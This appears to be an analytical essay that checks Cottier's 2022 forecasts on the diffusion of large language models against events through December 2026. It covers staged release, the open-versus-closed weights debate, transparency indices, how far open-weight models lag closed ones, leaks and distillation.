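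Two episodes from the GPT-2 period suggest what talks can achieve. One is Leahy's change of mind. The other is a dinner about publication norms that OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of AI companies and other groups, held in March 2019. The guests disagreed about whether companies should check papers for malicious uses before publishing, but a leader at one large industry lab left keen to explore adding such a check. Private persuasion can evidently work on individuals. Companies can also stop their employees from publishing, but universities mostly cannot, and Shevlane notes that nearly 500 organizations had papers at one major machine learning conference in 2020. Talks among three or four companies would leave most of the field free to publish the same idea.

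The security advice has the least support in the case studies, which did not cover theft or leaks. The data advice has a clearer drawback, since under it EleutherAI would not have released the Pile, the only dataset in the nine cases that outsiders could examine in full. Cottier thought all his proposals were probably worth carrying out, but he said he could easily change his mind and that the next step should be to think more about whether to do them.

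### The argument over openness

Cottier's advice leaves a few companies in control of the most capable models and much of the evidence about them. Someone who has a model's weights can inspect its internal workings, repeat the developer's experiments and publish unfavorable results without asking permission. Under staged release, researchers who wanted to study the larger versions of GPT-2 needed OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI's six-month report named only four partner groups. An API gives many more people access, but the company still decides what they can see.

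Defenders may also need the model before attackers build their own. Rowan Zellers led Grover, a 2019 project that trained models to write and detect fake news. He told Shevlane that the biggest danger lay in not releasing such models, because researchers would have no defense when someone malicious built a better one. Leahy came to a similar view about GPT-3. He had decided against releasing his version of GPT-2, but he wanted an open version of GPT-3 so that researchers with little money could study how it worked before more dangerous models arrived.

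Another argument for releasing models is that it could keep one developer from holding too much power. When Elon Musk and Sam Altman founded OpenAI in 2015, they argued for making AI freely available. They reasoned that many AI systems in many hands could contain an occasional bad actor, but nothing could stop a single dominant system that went wrong. OpenAI later moved away from this view. The worry about concentrated power applies to any company that alone decides who may use a powerful model, for what purpose, and how much the public learns about its faults.

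The main argument against releasing model weights is that nobody can take them back. A company with an API can watch for misuse, cut off a user or correct a fault for everyone at once, while downloaded copies keep their flaws unless each owner fixes them. Governments also find it easier to deal with a few developers than with hundreds. Opponents of open release add that outside researchers and auditors can get much of what they need through special access arrangements. Cottier's intuition was that AI would generally help attackers more than defenders, since detecting and undoing harm seems harder than causing it. GPT-2 offers little support for this view. By November 2019, OpenAI had found that the machine-written disinformation it worried about had not yet appeared on public platforms, although GPT-2 was a weak model and only nine months had passed since its announcement.

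*Beyond Release* (2025) separates a model's release from access to it, which also depends on computing resources, technical skill and how useful the model is to the person who has it. Holding the weights of a model the size of GPT-3, for example, would take at least five of the best chips of 2022, so a small research group might have got more from a closed model with a cheap API than from open weights it could not run. This weakens both the claim that open weights spread power widely and the fear that anyone could misuse them.

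*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* argues that as hardware and methods improve, more developers can afford a given level of performance, but the biggest spenders can also reach a higher one. Withholding a model therefore only delays others from gaining its capabilities, and companies with the most compute may stay ahead even when others can match their older models. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) argue in *Position Paper* that nobody yet understands the effects of different kinds of access well enough to choose between them responsibly.

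Cottier (2022), in *Background for "Understanding the diffusion of large language models"*, also counted better defense against misuse among the benefits of diffusion, but had no thoroughly reasoned conclusion about how the benefits compare with the harms. He still thought it would be good overall if the top developers published less. He suggested holding back artifacts that do more harm than good, while still spreading ones that help people use AI responsibly, such as tools for deploying models safely. He left the question of which artifacts belong in each group to later research.

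## The study's forecasts and what has happened since

Cottier's forecasts start from December 2022. Four years later, there is enough evidence to judge some of them, but others run to the end of 2027 or later.

| Forecast | Cottier's confidence | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The top three developers become more closed on average | 70% | Probably right about technical details; flagship weights were already closed |
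| Google openly releases fewer of its best language models | 65% | Right, measured against 2019–22 |
| Reactive openness lasts at least five years | 70% and 80% for its two premises | On course, with a year to run |
| The leaders stay more than two years ahead of other actors | No figure | Wrong for the strongest rivals, unclear for everyone else |
| After five years, this openness shrinks substantially | Over 50% | Too early to score |

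### What the leading developers disclose

Cottier worded the first forecast in two ways. In one, he was 70% confident that the top three developers would be more closed on average than in 2022 in each year until transformative AI arrives. In the other, he expected them to become more closed on average "from now on". The first version would be false if the developers were more open than in 2022 in any single year, and nobody can confirm it until transformative AI exists. The second is easier to judge. Both apply to whichever companies lead at the time. Cottier named Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, but Google merged its main AI group with DeepMind in 2023, and Anthropic is now among the leaders.

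The publication of implementation details has changed the most. Developers almost always published them in Cottier's nine cases, but OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety. Outsiders now have to estimate details that OpenAI used to publish. The research group Epoch AI marks its database entry for GPT-5 as speculative, and has no compute figure for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

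Papers have also become harder to publish at Google DeepMind. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had tightened its approval process and could hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. DeepMind had already held back the Gopher paper for an estimated nine months, but a standing rule affects more papers than a decision about one model.

The broadest measure of disclosure is an annual index of AI companies' transparency. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and found that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google six and Anthropic five. Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, and how people use their models.

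The drop in the index is weaker evidence for Cottier's forecast than it appears. The index began in 2023, when the average was 37, so it has no figure for 2022. Much of the rise in 2024 came from reports that companies wrote for the index, whereas in 2025 the researchers had to compile the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic. They also rewrote the indicators that year, a change that Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, asks readers to bear in mind. Only 34 of the 100 indicators cover the data, compute, code and other resources behind a model. Some of the others, such as those on whistleblower protection, have little to do with diffusion. The scores are also for older models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

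Some of the decline in disclosure is real regardless of how the index is scored. AI21 Labs, which developed Jurassic-1-Jumbo, reported to the index in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10^23 FLOP of compute for its flagship model, but it did not disclose its compute use in 2025. Its overall score still rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, so a company can become more transparent in general while withholding a number that competitors would find useful.

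By contrast, access has widened. In 2022 the public could not use Gopher or PaLM, but anyone can now pay to use the flagship models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through an API. Developers of the most capable models still mostly withhold the weights, as the developers of GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM did. OpenAI did release the weights of a smaller model, gpt-oss-120b, on August 5, 2025, two days before it launched GPT-5. The smaller model scores 141 on Epoch AI's general index of capability, and GPT-5 scores 150. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B, released in July, scores 146, so OpenAI gave its rivals little that they could not already download.

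The looser forecast therefore looks right about how developers build their best models, which is the information Cottier thought mattered most to diffusion, but it looks wrong if the right to use a model counts as a form of publication.

### Google's best models

The second forecast concerned trained models only, not papers. Cottier was 65% confident because Google's record was mixed:

| Model | Announced | Weights released? |
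|---|---|---|
| T5 | October 2019 | Yes |
| GShard | October 2020 | No |
| Switch Transformer | January 2021 | Yes |
| FLAN | September 2021 | No, only some code |
| LaMDA | January 2022 | No |
| PaLM | April 2022 | No |

Google has since kept its flagship Gemini models closed. Epoch AI lists Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro as available only through an API. The forecast is correct if the baseline is two releases out of six. But Cottier also phrased it as fewer releases than "today", and in 2022 Google had released neither of its two most recent models. If those two models are the baseline, the forecast could not have come true, because the release rate was already zero.

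Google also publishes the weights of a separate family of models called Gemma. It released Gemma 4 31B in April 2026, with some restrictions on use, six weeks after Gemini 3.1 Pro. This release does not contradict a forecast about Google's best models, but even a correct forecast is a poor measure of how much Google contributes to diffusion, because a company can keep the weights of its best model private and still release those of another model that many people find useful.

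### Open releases by other developers

The forecast of continued reactive openness rested on two premises. Cottier gave 70% to the first, that at least one developer able to match the best models within a year would want to spread capabilities on purpose. He gave 80% to the second, that poorly funded groups would stay frustrated by their lack of access and that a richer developer would respond if one existed. He did not multiply them, but together they imply

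0.7 × 0.8 = 56%

which is less confident than his prose, where he simply says he expects the dynamic to continue.

The first premise has held so far. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that it matched Claude Fable 5.1, a closed Anthropic model that was then 64 days old. Several earlier open-weight models came out within six months of a closed equivalent.

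The companies releasing open-weight models have changed. Cottier gave Meta as an example of a developer that might keep up and share its models. Lambert's (2026) timeline in *Open Language Models* lists 18 important open-weight releases since February 2023. Meta made four of the eight in 2023 and 2024 but none of the ten since. Nine of those ten came from Chinese companies, and the other was OpenAI's gpt-oss.

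Meta's newer Muse models show why a developer's past openness is a poor guide to its later releases. Epoch AI lists the first of them, Muse Spark (April 2026), as available only through an API. It scored 155, against 157 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 152 for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released that month. Meta had nearly caught up with the leaders, and this time it withheld the weights. It may have partly reversed that decision later. In an October lecture, Lambert listed Muse with Llama among open-weight families, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that a major American lab, which its introduction does not name, had returned to open weights by September. By December, however, the best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo.

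Alibaba divides its models in a similar way. It released the weights of Qwen3-235B but offered Qwen3-Max, which has about a trillion parameters, only through an API. The larger model scored no higher on Epoch AI's index, so Alibaba did not simply withhold the model with the best score.

Meta, BigScience and EleutherAI were reacting to closed models in 2022. Developers that still release models may be doing the same, but a company can also release weights to win customers or set a standard, and the timelines don't show which motive applies. Open releases are also usually incomplete. Mozilla examined 16 notable ones and found that none came with the description of the training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. In the transparency index, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30 points, below the average for all companies. There are exceptions outside the frontier, such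 as a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model, much as BigScience had tried to do with BLOOM.

### How far open-weight models lag

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days from when a public closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights came out. He uses the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which keeps a common scale over time. By this measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Amazon Ergo was 175.

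Others have used different tests to measure the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI has published several estimates, collected in *Open-weight models*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the gap in hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, on release day | About 2 to 6 months for several flagships |
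| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
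| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Estimates of open models' lag differ partly because they measure it at different times. Between releases, the lag grows by a day every day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, although neither it nor the model it was compared with had changed. Release-day figures therefore make open models look closer than averages over time do.

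The gap between public and private benchmarks is probably more important. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and the questions can end up in the training data. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so outsiders cannot easily correct for these effects. If the private benchmarks are closer to real use, the usual figure of three or four months is too low by half or more.

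The lag also depends on the skill. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a four-month-old Claude model on short hacking tasks but only a seven-month-old one on long exercises. CAISI, the American government's counterpart, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The tests also need to change over time, since a benchmark that every model passes can no longer show a gap. SemiAnalysis divides its comparison of open and closed models from 2022 on into eras, and starts with four benchmarks that mattered in 2023.

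Small differences between estimates may be noise. Epoch AI's average gap since January 2026 is 8 points, but the uncertainty range for a single model is often about 11 points wide. In April, the range was 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6 and 155 to 166 for GPT-5.5.

Mozilla's estimate shows what a lag means in practice. It uses data from METR, a group that measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. For closed models that length doubled every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that they could handle tasks

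2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long. For open models the length doubled every 3.9 months, which would close the gap if it continued. The benchmarks in the LessWrong post point the other way, with the smallest gap in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek-R1.

All these methods compare open models with closed models that the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, as DeepMind did with Gopher. Open models therefore trail the leaders' best work by at least the published lag.

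The lag has still shortened a great deal since Cottier's study, when an open-weight model of similar quality to GPT-3 took about 26 months to appear. A 2024 Epoch AI study that Cottier helped lead put the lag at about a year. Raschka's figure for Llama 3.1 405B, released in the summer of 2024, is 71 days. The older and newer figures come from different methods and do not form a single trend.

### Falling costs and the two-year lead

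Cheaper training explains part of the change. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, which the previous section introduced, expresses a model's performance p as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money a developer spends on compute, f_h converts money into arithmetic operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips raise f_h and better methods raise f_a. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* calls the falling price of a given performance the access effect, and the rising performance from a given budget the performance effect.

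Epoch AI's figures fit this account. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. This is a little over a quarter of the estimate for the original GPT-4, yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 and the original GPT-4 scores 126. Kimi K2.5's training compute was also about a tenth of the speculative estimate for GPT-5, which had reached 150 five months earlier. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep making new kinds of work possible.

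The simple version of the model holds each developer's spending constant and assumes that everyone has the same methods. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* discusses what happens without those assumptions. Leaders have increased their spending faster than others and can keep their best methods private, which both widen the gap. A leader that releases its weights narrows the gap, because others get the model without paying to train it. The gap can also narrow if performance approaches a ceiling, where extra compute no longer makes a model more useful.

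Cottier's fourth forecast was that the front-runners would stay more than two years ahead of other actors in the ability to produce the best model of the day. The forecast was wrong if it covered all rivals, because Moonshot was only months behind. But Cottier meant a gap between well-resourced developers and the rest, and said he was agnostic about which developers would be in each group. He also expected some outside developer to keep up within a year, so he must have counted that developer among the front-runners or placed it between the two groups.

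The open-weight lag cannot settle the narrower forecast about what a university or volunteer group could train itself, because it tracks the best model that anyone releases. EleutherAI could not get enough chips to match GPT-3, and training Kimi K2.5 took about 18 times as much compute as GPT-3. A gap of more than two years is therefore plausible for such groups, but testing this would require comparing the models they train with the frontier models of two years earlier.

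Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card performed as well as the best models from a year or less earlier. Groups that could never train such a model can now download and study one, so they have less reason for the frustration that Cottier expected to drive open releases.

### Leaks and distillation

Cottier's study left out leaks, and one happened within three months of its publication. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, as it had with OPT-175B. About a week later someone posted the weights online for anyone to download, and the leak showed that such a restriction protects little once a single recipient shares a copy.

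Distillation is another route, and it doesn't require access to the weights. A developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. The new model gains some of the stronger model's abilities at much less cost than developing them independently. DeepSeek did this openly in January 2025, when it used its own R1 to train smaller models and released them. That month OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had also trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms forbid.

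Cottier treated an API as a way to let people use a model while its capabilities stayed with the developer, but distillation weakens that distinction. A competitor that can buy enough of the model's answers can use them to copy part of what the weights contain. The developer can still limit how much anyone buys and close suspicious accounts. The competitor also has to wait until the stronger model is available, so distillation can shorten its lag more easily than it can put it ahead.

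Nobody has shown how much of the shorter lag comes from distillation. In April 2026, Epoch AI was still asking whether distillation could help Chinese and open-model companies compete with the frontier. Companies could supply some of the evidence by answering the 2025 transparency index's question about which models theirs derive from, including any used as teachers. The same edition added an indicator on how companies prevent theft of their model weights.

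### Whether openness will shrink after 2027

Cottier thought it more than 50% likely that reactive openness would shrink substantially after five years. He said this could happen if the leading developers pulled so far ahead that no one could copy them, or if the developers that kept up decided that releasing such powerful models had become too dangerous. The five years end in December 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

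A lag of a few months gives little sign that the first forecast is coming true. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that it still might, because companies with many users may be able to keep training their models on those users' feedback, and a developer that only releases weights would not receive the same data.

The case for the second has grown stronger. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. Each attack cost about $1,000. The gap of four to seven months that AISI measured in hacking ability is also down from six to ten months for earlier models, which leaves defenders less time to prepare.

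So far, neither developers nor the American government have drawn Cottier's conclusion. Mozilla reports that the government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary review of frontier models for hacking risk reportedly does not cover open models. In the same article, the head of Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, argues that open models let defenders reuse what works against one attack to stop many more. A critic replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

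Meta and Alibaba kept Muse Spark and Qwen3-Max closed, respectively, which suggests a third way, not listed by Cottier, that open releases could become less important. A developer may share its models while it is behind and stop once it has something worth selling. This could happen even while several companies can still match the frontier, and without any of them deciding that openness is too dangerous.
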